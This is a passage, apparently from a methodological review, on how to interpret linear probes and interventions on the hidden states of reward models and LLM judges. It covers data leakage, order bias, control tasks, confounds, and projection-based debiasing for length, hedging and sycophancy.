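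Nested validation solves the problem by choosing the layer without using the test data. Di Cicco (2026), in *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation*, used it to select and test a probe that predicts whether a model's code will pass its tests. The probe reads the hidden state at the last prompt token, before the model writes anything. Di Cicco randomly split 444 programming tasks into 80% for training and 20% for testing, and chose the layer and the penalty by cross-validation within the training set. Di Cicco then refitted the chosen probe on the whole training set and scored it once on the test set.

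Across 50 such splits, the average AUROC was 0.881. The signal was strong, but the chosen layer varied a good deal. Layer 30 was chosen 16 times, layer 29 13 times and layer 33 8 times, and each of the eight candidate layers was chosen at least twice. Cross-validated AUROC differed by only 0.005 between the best and worst layers. Di Cicco suggests that the slight decline after layer 30 reflects a shift toward predicting the next token, but a difference this small hardly needs an explanation. The experiment also covered only layers 29 to 36 of a 36-layer model, so it can't show whether middle layers would have been better.

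Di Cicco's 95% interval of ±0.008 for the average is also too narrow to apply to new tasks, because all 50 splits reuse the same 444 tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 on that many tasks has a standard error of roughly 0.018.

Claiming that one layer is better than another requires a confidence interval for the difference in their accuracy. Both probes rank the same pairs, so only pairs that exactly one probe ranks correctly contribute to the difference. Suppose a probe at layer 15 ranks 124 of 200 pairs correctly and one at the last layer ranks 116, a difference of 4 points. If layer 15 alone is right on 14 pairs and the last layer alone on 6, the 95% interval for the difference runs from −0.3 to 8.3 points. If the counts are 34 and 26, it runs from −3.6 to 11.6. Neither result would establish that layer 15 is better, but 2,000 pairs with the same proportions would in the first case and probably in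 the second. These intervals assume that the researcher chose layer 15 on other data and that each pair has a different prompt. If several pairs share a prompt, the interval should come from resampling whole prompts.

### When can curves for different signals be compared?

Suppose one study finds that toxicity probes peak at layer 10 and another finds that preference probes peak at layer 20. If the studies used different models, texts or pooling rules, any of these differences could explain the gap. A fair comparison uses the same model, the same prompts and replies with a label for each signal, the same tokens and the same number of training examples. *When Probing Accuracy Saturates, Fragility Resolves* (2026) follows part of this approach by applying the same probing procedure to four datasets, so that only the dataset varies. For one dataset, the probe must also score at least 10 points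 higher than a classifier that uses only the words.

The same study defines a signal's onset as the first layer with at least 60% accuracy. This is convenient, but it can be badly misleading when some labels are noisier than others. If a fraction ε of balanced test labels is wrong at random, a probe with true accuracy a will have a measured accuracy of

0.5 + (a − 0.5)(1 − 2ε).

Label errors alone can make one signal reach a given accuracy at a later layer than another. For example, toxicity and preference might have the same true accuracy at every layer, rising in a straight line from 50% before the first layer to 90% at layer 32. If all the toxicity labels are correct, the toxicity curve reaches 60% at layer 8. If 35% of the preference labels are wrong, the preference curve doesn't reach 60% until layer 27, 19 layers later, and ends at only 62%.

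Dividing each layer's gain over the baseline by the best layer's gain removes this effect, because random errors shrink both gains by the same factor. The result is the share of the best gain that each layer reaches, and in the example both signals reach half at layer 16. The baseline should suit the signal, for example word overlap for topic, a list of rude words for toxicity and reply length for preference. If a probe barely beats its baseline, the division mostly magnifies noise, and the curve isn't useful for comparison.

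Correcting the scores doesn't fully correct for noise in the training labels. By the earlier rough rule for noisy labels, 10,000 training pairs with 35% errors are only as useful as about 900 clean ones. The preference probe would therefore be less accurate than the toxicity probe even if both signals were equally easy to read, and the gap could be larger at layers where a probe needs many examples. The researcher can check this by corrupting the toxicity labels to the same degree and redrawing the toxicity curve. If its half-gain layer moves toward the one for preference, label noise caused at least part of the apparent difference in depth.

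## How can a good probe score be false?

Mistakes in an experiment can produce a high probe score even when the hidden states contain little information about the label. Kirin found such mistakes in his study of preference and published a detailed correction in July. The first version of the study, *Relational Preference Encoding in Looped Transformer Internal States* (April 2026), reported results on HH-RLHF for a difference probe, a single-reply probe and an "evaluator", a nonlinear network of about 5 million parameters that takes the hidden states of both replies. The table shows how the correction changed their accuracy. The higher figures quoted earlier for the two probes, 61.5% and 54.9%, come from another version of the study, *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States*.

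| Classifier | April 2026 | July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear evaluator | 95.2% | 63.9% |
| Difference probe | 84.5% | 56.5% |
| Single-reply probe | 21.75% | 54.2% |

The 95.2% accuracy was suspiciously high from the start. Kirin estimated that annotators disagree on 25% to 30% of HH-RLHF pairs. If all pairs are equally hard, even a predictor that always knew the true preference would match only 82% to 85% of the labels. Kirin attributed the score to the evaluator measuring consistency with the model's own values rather than agreement with annotators. But the test labels were the annotators' choices, so this couldn't explain the score.

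### The preferred reply always came first

The evaluator takes two replies in order and returns a positive score if it rates the first higher. In Kirin's test, the preferred reply always came first, so a network could be 100% accurate by returning the same positive number every time. One of his early evaluators returned about +13 whichever reply came first. He fixed that failure, but a milder form remained. When Kirin retested the final evaluator for the correction, it was right on 94.8% of pairs in the test's order and on only 19.5% with the replies swapped. For about 75% of pairs, its score was positive in both orders.

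The remedy is to score both orders and keep only the part that depends on the replies. If f(A, B) is the score with A first, that part is

[f(A, B) − f(B, A)] / 2.

Suppose people preferred A, and the evaluator gives 1.0 with A first and 1.6 with B first. The original test counts this as correct because 1.0 is positive. The formula gives −0.3, so the evaluator scores B higher once its bias toward the first position is removed. Using the formula, its accuracy is 63.9%.

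Kirin had swapped the replies in 100 test pairs before publishing the first version. The scores in the two orders had a correlation of −0.94, which he took as evidence that the evaluator was comparing the replies. But adding a constant to the scores doesn't change their correlation, and here the constant was large enough that swapping the replies changed the sign of the score in only 25% of pairs.

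With further training, this share rose to 96%, while accuracy in the fixed order fell to 62.4%. Kirin interpreted the fall as overfitting, but much of it may have come from the bias weakening, since 62.4% is close to the corrected score.

A linear difference probe without an intercept can't have this fault, because swapping the replies always reverses the sign of its score.

### Rows from one pair were in both training and test data

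For the difference probe, Kirin entered each pair twice, as +Δ and −Δ, and then divided the rows between training and test sets without keeping pairs together. A probe that has memorised the right answer for +Δ automatically gets −Δ right as well. If 80% of the rows are in the training set, about 80% of test rows have their mirror image there. A probe that fits its training data perfectly would then have an accuracy of

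0.8 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9,

even if the states contained nothing about preference. A perfect fit was easy here, since the probe had only about 1,000 training examples and each state has 2,048 numbers. After Kirin kept pairs together, accuracy fell from 84.5% to 56.5%.

The same mistake pushed the single-reply probe below chance. The chosen and rejected versions of a conversation differ only in the final reply, so their averaged states are very similar, but their labels are opposite. If the chosen version is in the training set, a probe that has memorised it tends to label the rejected version "chosen" too. This leak affected the 74% of test rows whose other version was in the training set. If the probe was right on 54.2% of the remaining rows, as in the corrected result, its overall accuracy of 21.75% means it was right on about 10% of the leaked rows.

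Kirin had treated this result as his main evidence that a single reply's state doesn't encode preference. But reversing the answers of a classifier with 22% accuracy would raise its accuracy to 78%, so a score far below chance indicates a strong signal of some kind. A probe can legitimately score below chance on a new dataset where a shortcut points the other way. When the training and test rows are drawn at random from the same balanced data, leakage is the more likely explanation.

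Splitting the data by pair before creating any rows prevents this. A count of the pairs that appear on both sides of the split must then be zero. If several pairs share a prompt, the data should be split by prompt instead.

The correction greatly weakened Kirin's main claim. The difference probe's lead over the single-reply probe fell from 63 points in April to 1.0 point in July, when both probes ranked pairs. The 95% interval for the July lead barely excluded zero.

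### Truncation can make pairs identical

Cutting long texts to a maximum length can make a probe look worse than it is. If the cut removes both final replies, the two texts in an HH-RLHF pair become identical.

The difference between two identical states is zero, so a difference probe scores them as a tie. Suppose 10% of pairs are tied this way and the probe ranks 60% of the others correctly. If ties count as errors, its measured accuracy is 0.9 × 0.6 = 54%. If ties earn half credit, it is 59%. An experimenter can check for this fault by counting the pairs whose two token sequences are identical after truncation.

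Kirin points out that checking the data split can't reveal order bias, and that scoring both orders can't reveal leakage. A single test could have revealed both, though it takes more compute. Before creating any rows, the experimenter tosses a coin for each pair to decide which reply to call "chosen", then reruns the whole experiment, including training. The labels are meaningless, so accuracy should be close to 50%. An evaluator that always receives the "chosen" reply first could still approach 100%. The leaking difference probe would score up to about 90%, and the leaking single-reply probe would fall far below 50%.

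The experimenter has to assign the random labels before mirroring the data. If each row's label is randomised separately afterwards, +Δ and −Δ no longer always have opposite labels, and the leak has no effect on the score.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can also be accurate because it has memorised a label for each recurring input. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict each word's part of speech from the states of ELMo, an early language model with recurrent layers. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can predict these tags only by recognising the word and memorising its tag. Their measure, selectivity, is accuracy on the real labels minus accuracy on the random tags.

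| States | Probe | Real tags | Arbitrary tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELMo, layer 1 | Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| ELMo, layer 1 | Small neural network | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| ELMo, layer 2 | Linear | 96.6 | 65.2 | 31.4 |
| Untrained layers on ELMo's word vectors | Linear | 96.3 | 75.7 | 20.6 |

The neural network is only 0.1 points better than the linear probe on real tags but far better at memorising arbitrary ones, so its small advantage is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity also reverses the ranking of the layers. Layer 1 gives slightly higher accuracy, but Hewitt and Liang suggest that this is because words are easier to identify there, not because layer 1 represents parts of speech better. Similarly, an early layer might give the best accuracy on toxicity because a probe can identify rude words in it, even though a later layer contains more information about how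 the writer uses them.

Control tasks with arbitrary labels work for words because words recur between the training and test sets. Most replies in a preference dataset occur only once, so a probe can't learn a reply's arbitrary label in training and use it in the test. *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026) shows the same problem in probes that predict statistics of word sequences. The training and test sets had no sequences in common, so the control probe did worse than always predicting the average, which made selectivity higher than the real probe's own score. On two grammatical tasks in the same study, selectivity was negative because arbitrary labels for words were easier to predict than the real labels, so negative selectivity doesn't prove that the states lack the information.

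For whole replies, an experimenter can assign arbitrary labels to something that recurs across them, such as the topic. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses this approach for position. Its probes predict whether inserting a state from a model's written reasoning into another run leads to the right answer. Early positions succeed more often, so a probe could do well by recognising position alone. One control gives all states at a position the same arbitrary label, which measures how well a probe can recognise positions. Another shuffles the real labels among the states at each position, which preserves only each position's success rate. The real probes' AUROC was higher than the second control's by an average of 0.28 in a Llama model and 0.26 in a Qwen model.

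Shuffling toxicity labels within each topic would work the same way. Suppose half the comments in a dataset are about politics and half are about cooking, and 40% of the politics comments are toxic but only 5% of the cooking comments are. A probe that detects only the topic reaches an AUROC of 0.75. A probe can still reach 0.75 after the shuffle, so only a higher score is evidence of anything beyond topic.

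Hewitt and Liang assumed that only the probe can learn a control task's arbitrary labels, so they attributed any success on the task to the probe. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) disputes this. Its prompting method was 74% accurate on arbitrary tags, which would make it the least selective method in the comparison, although the study's other tests suggested the opposite. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) argues that a control task is unnecessary if memorising labels for words couldn't solve the real task. An on-topic probe would meet this condition if every prompt and every reply appeared equally often in matched and mismatched pairs, because memorising a label for a single text wouldn't help.

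### What each control rules out

Researchers sometimes use "control" for different kinds of comparison. In *Refit the Probe* (2026), for example, the control labels come from shuffling whole sequences of labels between inputs. On the task of deciding whether a count is odd or even, the control probes scored between 49.8% and 50.2%, while the real probes scored at least 99.97%. This is strong evidence that the real scores weren't due to chance. But because the shuffled labels have no consistent relation to the inputs, the comparison doesn't measure how well a probe can memorise labels for recurring words.

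| Control | Explanation it can rule out | Explanation it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Arbitrary but consistent labels | The probe memorised a label for each word, topic or source | A shortcut that really predicts the label, such as length |
| Shuffled labels | Chance and, if shuffled before creating rows, some kinds of leakage | Any shortcut that really predicts the label |
| Surface-feature baseline | The particular features in the baseline explain the score | Other features, such as style |
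| Untrained model | The architecture and the input alone explain the score | Training improved the states in some way unrelated to the label's meaning |

A surface feature can predict preference even when its baseline accuracy is below 50%. In Kirin's original manuscript, the length of the hidden-state vectors separated chosen from rejected replies with 43% accuracy, which he took to mean that length didn't explain the preference signal. The opposite rule would be right 57% of the time, slightly more often than the July difference probe. Unless the 43% was a chance result from a small sample, vector length was a serious alternative explanation for the probe's score. Mukherjee and Sitaram went beyond a separate baseline by removing nine surface features from the states before fitting their probes.

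An untrained model can also be a surprisingly strong baseline. Hewitt and Liang's linear probe scored almost as well on untrained layers on top of ELMo's word vectors as on ELMo's trained second layer, with a gap of no more than 0.3 points. For a reward model, probing a copy with all its weights randomized would show what the architecture contributes, and probing the pretrained model would show what was there before preference training.

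### When the signals are confounded

A label is confounded with another property if the two tend to occur together in the data, and in the most extreme case they always do. In *Linear Probes Detect Task Format, Not Reasoning Mode*, Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) took 250 questions from each of three benchmarks, each for a different type of reasoning. A linear probe on layer 32 of the 40-layer Qwen3-14B identified the reasoning type with 100% accuracy. But it could do this by recognising the benchmark, since all the questions of each type came from the same one.

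The researchers then used regression to remove the benchmark, the number of answer options and the response length from the states, and accuracy fell to about 33.5%, which is chance. They conclude that format explains the whole result, but the experiment can't establish that because benchmark and reasoning type are the same label here. Removing the benchmark subtracts each benchmark's average state, which leaves all three reasoning types with the same average. A linear probe would then drop to chance even if the model represented reasoning types perfectly. No statistical correction can separate format from reasoning type in this data. That would take several types of reasoning in the same format, or one type in several formats.

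The signals probed in a reward model can be partly confounded with other properties of the text. If toxic comments come mostly from political discussions and harmless ones from recipe sites, a toxicity probe may learn to detect politics. One remedy is to compute AUROC separately for each topic and average the results, so that each toxic text is compared only with harmless texts on the same topic. A probe that detects only the topic would then score 0.5.

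Both replies in a preference pair have the same prompt, so a probe can't identify the one people chose from the prompt's topic. It can still use differences between the replies, since preferred replies may be longer, less often abusive or more often on topic. The length difference can also be reversed. In Kirin's data, the rejected replies were slightly longer on average, at 169 tokens compared with 157.

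Pairs in which two signals conflict are especially useful for checking which one a probe detects. Suppose people preferred a blunt but useful reply to a polite one that didn't help, and a toxicity classifier gives the blunt reply a higher toxicity score. A preference probe that mostly detects toxicity will choose the polite reply. If a probe's accuracy is 65% overall but 30% on such pairs, it probably relies heavily on toxicity. These pairs may also be harder for other reasons, so a fair comparison needs pairs where the two signals agree and human preferences are equally clear.

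### Testing on a topic the probe hasn't seen

Testing a probe on topics it wasn't trained on can also show whether it relies on topic. *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, an early online report on the work of Gilg and colleagues, used this test on probes for a chat model's preferences between tasks. The model strongly preferred mathematics and fiction and avoided harmful requests, so a probe that only recognised these topics would predict many of its choices. The researchers therefore trained probes on 11 of 12 topics and tested them on the twelfth, leaving out each topic in turn.

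| Source of the vectors | Correlation with the model's preferences on new topics |
|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B, chat version | 0.82 |
| Gemma-3-27B, pretrained version | 0.63 |
| Embeddings from a small separate text model | 0.35 |

When the training data included all topics, the chat model's probe reached 0.86, so it lost little on new ones. The embedding baseline estimates how well one can predict the preferences from the content of the tasks, without the chat model's states. This baseline was weak, and its low score made the chat model's result look impressive. The author, who posts as gilg_oscar, later reported in a comment that embeddings from a stronger model, Qwen3, came close to the pretrained Gemma's result. The later paper by Gilg and colleagues used Qwen3-Embedding-8B as the baseline and covered 14 topics. On new topics, the correlation fell from 0.867 to 0.834 for Gemma and from 0.943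 to 0.872 for the larger Qwen-3.5-122B, but both probes still beat the stronger baseline.

The gap between the chat and pretrained versions is harder to interpret because the chat probe used a token that marks the start of the model's turn, while the pretrained probe used the last token of the prompt. As the author acknowledges, chat training may have taught the model to collect information at the turn marker. This could raise the chat probe's score without changing what the model represents about preference.

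A probe can also pass a held-out-topic test by using a shortcut that works across topics. Harmful requests can occur in coding, fiction and chemistry, so a probe that only detects harm could do well on any of them. Gilg and colleagues therefore tested whether their probe's scores change when the model's preferences do. By default, the probe scored harmful tasks well below harmless ones. When a prompt gave Gemma an evil persona, the probe scored the harmful tasks higher. A probe on the embeddings of the same conversations still scored the harmless tasks higher. Detecting harmful content alone would not have reversed the scores, so this result is better evidence than the held-out-topic test that their probe tracks preference.

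For human preferences in a reward model, the matching baseline is a probe trained on the difference between the two replies' text embeddings, with the same topics held out. The embedding model should be strong, and it should also receive the prompt. Otherwise, the reward model's probe may score higher only because it has access to more text.

### A checklist for reading a probing paper

- **Data split.** The researchers divided the data by pair or prompt before creating rows, and report that none appears on both sides.
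- **Order.** Any classifier that receives both replies has a score that combines the two orders.
- **Truncation.** The paper states which end of a long text the researchers cut and how many pairs became identical.
- **Plausibility.** The score isn't higher than label noise allows, or far below chance on data from the same source.
- **Baselines.** The comparison includes the most common answer, length, vocabulary and, for fit, word overlap.
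- **Controls.** The paper explains exactly what the researchers shuffled or assigned at random, and at which stage.
- **Confounds.** Each class contains texts from the same sources and topics, or there are results within topics and on new ones.
- **Layer choice.** The researchers chose the best layer without using the test data.

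## Does the model use what the probe reads?

A probe can detect toxicity in a reward model's hidden states even if toxicity has no effect on the score. Mukherjee and Sitaram distinguish between decodability, influence and use. A label is decodable if a probe can predict it from the states, and the states have influence if changing them changes the output. Use is a stronger claim, that the model relied on the probe's direction when it produced its own output. Their experiments on LLM judges establish decodability and influence, but they explicitly leave use open, so they avoid writing that a judge "knows" the right answer when its verdict is wrong.

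A large enough change to a hidden state in almost any direction will alter a network's output, so an altered output doesn't show that the network uses that direction. If adding a long toxicity vector to a state lowers the score, the reason may be that the resulting state is unlike any the later layers processed in training.

### Where the objection comes from

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy tested in *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (2020) whether a model encodes only what its task requires. Their models did natural language inference, deciding whether one sentence follows from another. They probed for verb tense and for whether the subject and object were singular or plural. For each property, they compared models that needed it for their task with models that didn't. The probes did about equally well on both groups when the models learned their word vectors from scratch.

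In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2021) proposed testing whether a model uses a property by removing it and measuring how the predictions change. For example, to test whether BERT uses parts of speech to predict a missing word, they removed that information from the hidden state, passed the edited state to the word-prediction layer and compared the predictions with the original ones. A probe's accuracy on a property was not correlated with how much that property mattered for BERT's predictions. They also used the method to revisit earlier claims, based on probe accuracy, about what BERT's different layers do.

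### At the reward head, arithmetic is enough

At the last layer of a reward model with a linear head, no experiment is needed to find the effect of a direction. The score is r = w·h + b, so moving the state h by α along a direction u of length 1 changes it by

r(h + αu) − r(h) = α w·u.

If u is at right angles to w, the change is zero for every α. Suppose a state consists of two numbers, quality and toxicity, and the head's weights are (1, 0). A reply with state (2, 5) scores 2. A probe with weights (0, 1) measures its toxicity perfectly, but lowering the toxicity from 5 to 0 leaves the score at 2. If the head's weights were (1, −0.3), the same change would raise the score from 0.5 to 2.

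In practice w·u is never exactly zero. Two random directions in a 4,096-dimensional space typically have a cosine similarity of around 0.016 in absolute value, so chance alone would produce a value near that.

A value near zero also doesn't show that the score is unrelated to toxicity. A trained probe gives little weight to noisy numbers, but the head may not. Suppose toxic replies are higher by 1 on both of a state's two numbers, but the second number varies much more from reply to reply. The probe will rely almost entirely on the first number. If the head has weights (0, −1), w·u is close to zero, yet toxic replies score 1 point lower on average. For this reason, w·d is also worth computing, where d is the average toxic state minus the average harmless one. It equals the difference between the two groups' average scores.

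### Why earlier layers need experiments

Before the last layer, this calculation can miss a real effect on the score or predict one that doesn't occur, because later layers transform the state. In the earlier example, layer 29 copies quality into the number that the head uses. The quality direction at layer 15 is at right angles to w, but changing the state along it changes the score. Later layers can also cancel a change that would have affected the score if the head had been applied immediately.

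A very small push changes the score by approximately α g·u, where g is the gradient of the score with respect to the state at that layer. But g differs from text to text, and the approximation can fail for larger pushes.

Mukherjee and Sitaram measured how misleading the direct calculation can be. They ranked the components of 41 judges by each one's direct contribution to the verdict, then by how much disabling it changed the verdict. The two rankings had a correlation of only 0.31. Direct contributions peaked at layer 30 and causal effects at layer 18. About 82% of the bias effect they traced passed through other components on its way to the output, and a direct calculation doesn't include that part.

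The correlation was similarly low in reward models, at 0.32. An earlier analysis had put it at about 0.97, but a check with random components showed that figure was an artifact.

### Three ways to change a state

Researchers mainly use three interventions. In steering, they add αu to the hidden state at one layer, run the remaining layers as usual and compare the new score with the old one. They repeat this for several positive and negative values of α. They also add random vectors of the same length to measure how much of the effect comes from disturbing the state at all. If texts normally differ by about 1 along u, the effect of a shift of 20 is weak evidence of how the model handles real replies.

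Projection removes what is already there. The component of h along u is (u·h)u, so the edited state is

h′ = h − (u·h)u.

After the direction u is projected out, a linear probe with weights u gives every text the same score. Another probe might still detect the property along a different direction, so researchers often use iterative nullspace projection: they fit a new probe, project out its direction as well, and repeat until a probe does no better than a baseline. Even then, if they edit an earlier layer, attention in later layers can bring the information back from tokens they didn't edit.

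Patching copies a state from one run into another. For a reward model, the researcher runs the prompt with reply A and with reply B, saves the last token's state at layer ℓ in the run with B, then reruns A with the saved state in place of its own. The share of the score difference that the patch transfers is

(r_patched − r_A) / (r_B − r_A).

If A scores 1, B scores 5 and the patched run scores 3, the share is 0.5. After the last layer, the share is always 1 because the head receives only B's state. Before the first layer, it is 0 if both texts end with the same marker. The share must therefore rise somewhere in between, and only the depth at which it rises is informative.

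A patch also copies everything in the state, including length and tone, so it can't show which property mattered. A more specific version replaces only the component along u:

h_A + (u·h_B − u·h_A)u.

This keeps the change within the range that real replies produce, which makes it better evidence of use than a large push.

### How removal can mislead

Removing one property can damage others that go with it in the data. Let v be a quality direction and t a toxicity direction at right angles to it, and suppose the reward head uses only quality, so w = v. If the toxic replies in the dataset are also worse, the average toxic state minus the average harmless one might point along

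u = 0.8t − 0.6v.

A reply with quality q and toxicity τ has the state qv + τt, and its original score is q. After the researcher projects out u, its score is

0.64q + 0.48τ.

The score now depends less on quality and rises with toxicity, which had no effect before. A researcher who saw only a large change in scores might wrongly conclude that the model had relied on toxicity. Using toxic and harmless replies of equal quality to find u would prevent this.

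Removal can also miss a property that the model uses. If two directions carry the same information, removing one may hardly change the ranking.

### Removing biases from reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, applied projection to five reward models, including three from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and OpenAssistant's DeBERTa encoder. They edited the last layer's state just before the head. Each direction was the difference between two averages, for example over long and concise correct answers to the same math questions. With a linear head and several directions p_k at right angles to each other, this is equivalent to keeping the states and replacing the head's weights with

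w′ = w − Σ (w·p_k) p_k.

The method therefore edits how the model turns its final state into a score, and shows nothing about how earlier layers produced that state.

For length, Fein and colleagues measured how often each model scored a correct answer above an incorrect one. The correct answers were either concise, about as long as the incorrect ones, or verbose rewrites nearly three times as long. The table gives these percentages before and after removing the length direction.

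| Reward model | Concise correct answer | Verbose correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5 → 45.8 | 83.7 → 46.6 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 0.6B | 79.3 → 78.9 | 67.5 → 75.9 |
| Skywork-V2, Qwen 8B | 84.9 → 84.5 | 71.0 → 81.4 |
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 81.2 → 81.9 | 56.2 → 75.5 |
| Skywork-V2, Llama 8B | 75.2 → 75.3 | 67.7 → 69.8 |

The DeBERTa model had been choosing the longer answer, and without the length direction it did no better than chance. The newer models had the opposite bias and often scored a short wrong answer above a long correct one. Removing the length direction reduced this bias in all four newer models, though not significantly in the last.

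Hedging gave similar results. When Fein and colleagues added "I'm not entirely sure" to correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6 points. After they removed the uncertainty direction, the penalty was between −3.6 and 1.8 points. Removing the direction for the correct option's position in a multiple-choice list helped in only three of the five models. Removing the length, position and uncertainty directions together lowered average accuracy on RewardBench 2 only from 70.1% to 69.3%.

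These are good demonstrations of influence and, because the head is linear, they also come close to showing use. The score is the sum of (w·u)(u·h) and a part that doesn't depend on u, so a direction along which real replies differ contributes to their scores. It is still unclear whether the direction represents only the property it is named after.

Some evidence suggests that the model doesn't use what the probe reads. In one Skywork model, removing the uncertainty direction cut the average score difference between chosen and rejected replies on RewardBench 2 by about three quarters, from 20.2 to 5.2. Yet accuracy changed by no more than 0.6 points in any of the three Skywork models. Fein and colleagues interpret such narrowing as the removal of spurious correlations, but hedging seems unlikely to account for three quarters of the difference between good and bad replies. Since the models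 score hedged answers lower, the direction probably also contains some of the information the head generally uses to rank replies, while other directions carry enough of the same information to preserve the ranking.

A test of stated confidence gives clearer evidence of damage. Fein and colleagues added "low", "medium" or "high" confidence to each correct answer and recorded which version the model scored highest. They then correlated that confidence level with whether the model had ranked the correct answer first, so a higher correlation means better calibration. Removing the confidence directions raised the correlation from 0.18 to 0.39 in the 8B Qwen model but lowered it from 0.35 to 0.13 in Skywork's Llama model, apparently because full removal erased useful information along with the bias. With half-strength removal, the correlation in the Llama model stayed at 0.35.

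The trade-off was worse for sycophancy, here a preference for replies that agree with the user. On one benchmark, removing the agreement direction cut the 8B Qwen model's rate of siding with a wrong suggestion from 36.5% to 16.0%. But it also cut the rate at which a correct suggestion kept the model from making a mistake, from 57.0% to 16.8%. In the AllenAI model, both rates got worse on multiple-choice math questions.

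Fein and colleagues classify sycophancy and a preference for particular models' writing styles as "high-complexity" biases that resist simple linear correction. Helpful and harmful agreement are the same behavior, and telling them apart requires knowing which answer is right. A single agreement direction can't do that even if agreement is represented linearly, so the sycophancy experiment doesn't show that the representation is nonlinear. For style, linear classifiers initially reached a moderate AUROC of 0.66 to 0.85. Removing one direction lowered this to about 0.54 or less in four of the five models, which would also fit a weak but linear signal.

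None of these directions represented toxicity or fit. Removing a toxicity direction might do little harm, as with length, or have both good and bad effects, as with agreement.

### Neurons shared by helpfulness and harmlessness

In *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models*, Tanwar and Atanasova (2026) intervened on individual neurons instead of directions. They trained 54 small reward models from the SmolLM2 and GPT-2 families on the helpful part of HH-RLHF, the harmless part, or both. In each helpful-only and harmless-only model, they selected the neurons with the highest average activation on the kind of data the model was trained on. The helpful and harmless sets overlapped by about 50%, compared with 30% for neurons drawn at random in the same proportions from each layer.

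Setting the shared neurons to zero in the models trained on both parts lowered accuracy by 10.0 points on harmlessness tasks and 4.4 points on helpfulness tasks. Zeroing the neurons that belonged to only one set lowered accuracy by at most 1.2 points.

Tanwar and Atanasova conclude that the two objectives compete for the same neurons, but high activation is weak evidence that a neuron serves an objective. Both kinds of model started from the same pretrained network and processed similar conversations, so neurons that are highly active on any text would appear in both sets. Zeroing them would also do more damage than zeroing less active ones. A better baseline would use neurons that were equally active in the pretrained network.

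They also report that removing harmlessness neurons from the harmless-only models improved performance on tasks that reward helpful answers, and infer that these neurons suppress helpfulness. A simpler possible explanation is that the removal made the models' scores noisier, which would also explain why the scores became more concentrated around zero. On XSTest, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 71.2% for requests a model should refuse and rose from 5.8% to 32.8% for requests it should answer. Both moved about 27 points toward the 50% expected from guessing. A model that guessed on 58% of the pairs and was otherwise unchanged would have accuracies of about 70% and 31%.

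Patching provides better evidence of conflict. Tanwar and Atanasova copied the shared neurons' activations into a mixed model, once from the helpful-only model and once from the harmless-only one. They recorded +1 if both patches moved accuracy in the same direction and −1 if they moved it in opposite directions. The average on harmlessness tasks was −0.50, compared with +0.38 for random neurons. On helpfulness tasks it was −0.04, so the opposing effects are clear only on harmlessness tasks.

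### When can an intervention change a judge's verdict?

Mukherjee and Sitaram gave each of 41 judges questions with two answers, running each question with the answers in both orders. At ten depths, they copied the state at the verdict position from one run to the other. A judge's causal decision depth is the shallowest depth at which this changed the verdict on most of its 8 to 12 test items. The median was 0.58 of the way through the layers. A lens, which applies the model's own output layer to earlier states, first matched the final verdict at a median depth of 0.91. In 34 of the 39 judges with both measurements, the causal decision depth was shallower than the depth at which the lens first matched the final verdict.

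With ten depths and few items per judge, the 0.58 is approximate, but the gap between 0.58 and 0.91 is much larger than the spacing between depths. Two judges had no depth at which a patch changed most verdicts. A judge that always chose the first answer would produce this result, since both runs would give the same verdict.

A linear probe newly fitted to predict the judge's own verdict might still detect it at an earlier layer, just as a new probe might succeed earlier than the reward lens. Mukherjee and Sitaram did find that a tuned lens detected the verdict no earlier on easy items, but a probe fitted only to the verdict would be a better test.

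Across 39 judges, the correlation between causal decision depth (how early a judge's verdict could be changed) and the gain from a probe for human preference was 0.06. Mukherjee and Sitaram cite this as consistent with their distinction between what a probe can decode and what influences the verdict. The 95% interval runs from about −0.26 to 0.37, so a moderate relationship is still possible, and rough measurements of depth would tend to hide one.

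Their interventions on bias were more specific. Disabling the attention heads most responsible for position bias reduced it by 33% to 54%, compared with about 3% for random heads. Disabling heads selected on one benchmark reduced the bias by 51% on others. Projecting out a length direction moved their measure of length bias from 0.41 to −0.11, a slight overcorrection. This is fairly strong evidence that length affected the verdicts, since removing an existing component removed the bias. However, agreement with human labels stayed the same, so removing the bias didn't improve the judges' verdicts.

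Steering the judges along directions taken from probes flipped the verdict in about 67% of cases. This shows that those directions can influence the verdict, but steering along a direction can change a verdict even if that direction played little part in the original one. It remains unknown whether the judges used the human-preference direction that made the probes much more accurate than the judges' own verdicts on LLMBar.

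### Does preference training act in a single layer?

*Alignment Is Localized* (Chaudhury, 2025) makes the much stronger claim that alignment lies in a narrow band of middle layers. Chaudhury compared the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.2-1B, which has 16 layers, on 80 preference pairs. Copying the tuned model's states into the base model at a middle layer increased the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one. Copying them at early or late layers had little effect.

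The supporting regression is weak evidence for this. It predicts the effect of patching from the distance between the two models' states at each layer, with a LASSO penalty that set every coefficient except layer 8's to zero. Distances at neighboring layers tend to rise and fall together, and LASSO often keeps one of several such predictors and drops the rest, so the other layers may still matter. Layer 8's coefficient was also negative (−0.18), meaning that a larger difference between the models at that layer predicted a smaller gain. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that the difference produces alignment.

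The small effect of late layers is also puzzling. If a patch replaces all the base model's token states after the last layer with the tuned model's, the two models should produce almost the same output. A small effect there would mean tuning had barely changed the relative probability of the chosen replies. Larger effects in the middle might then come from joining the early layers of one model to the late layers of the other.

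Chaudhury also reports that four directions at layer 9 reproduce nearly the whole effect. The text gives their share of the variance as about 15%, but a table lists a "variance ratio" of 0.986. The paper calls the tuning method supervised fine-tuning in one place and DPO in another. Chaudhury acknowledges that the experiment covers one model pair and part of one dataset. The models also write replies instead of scoring them.

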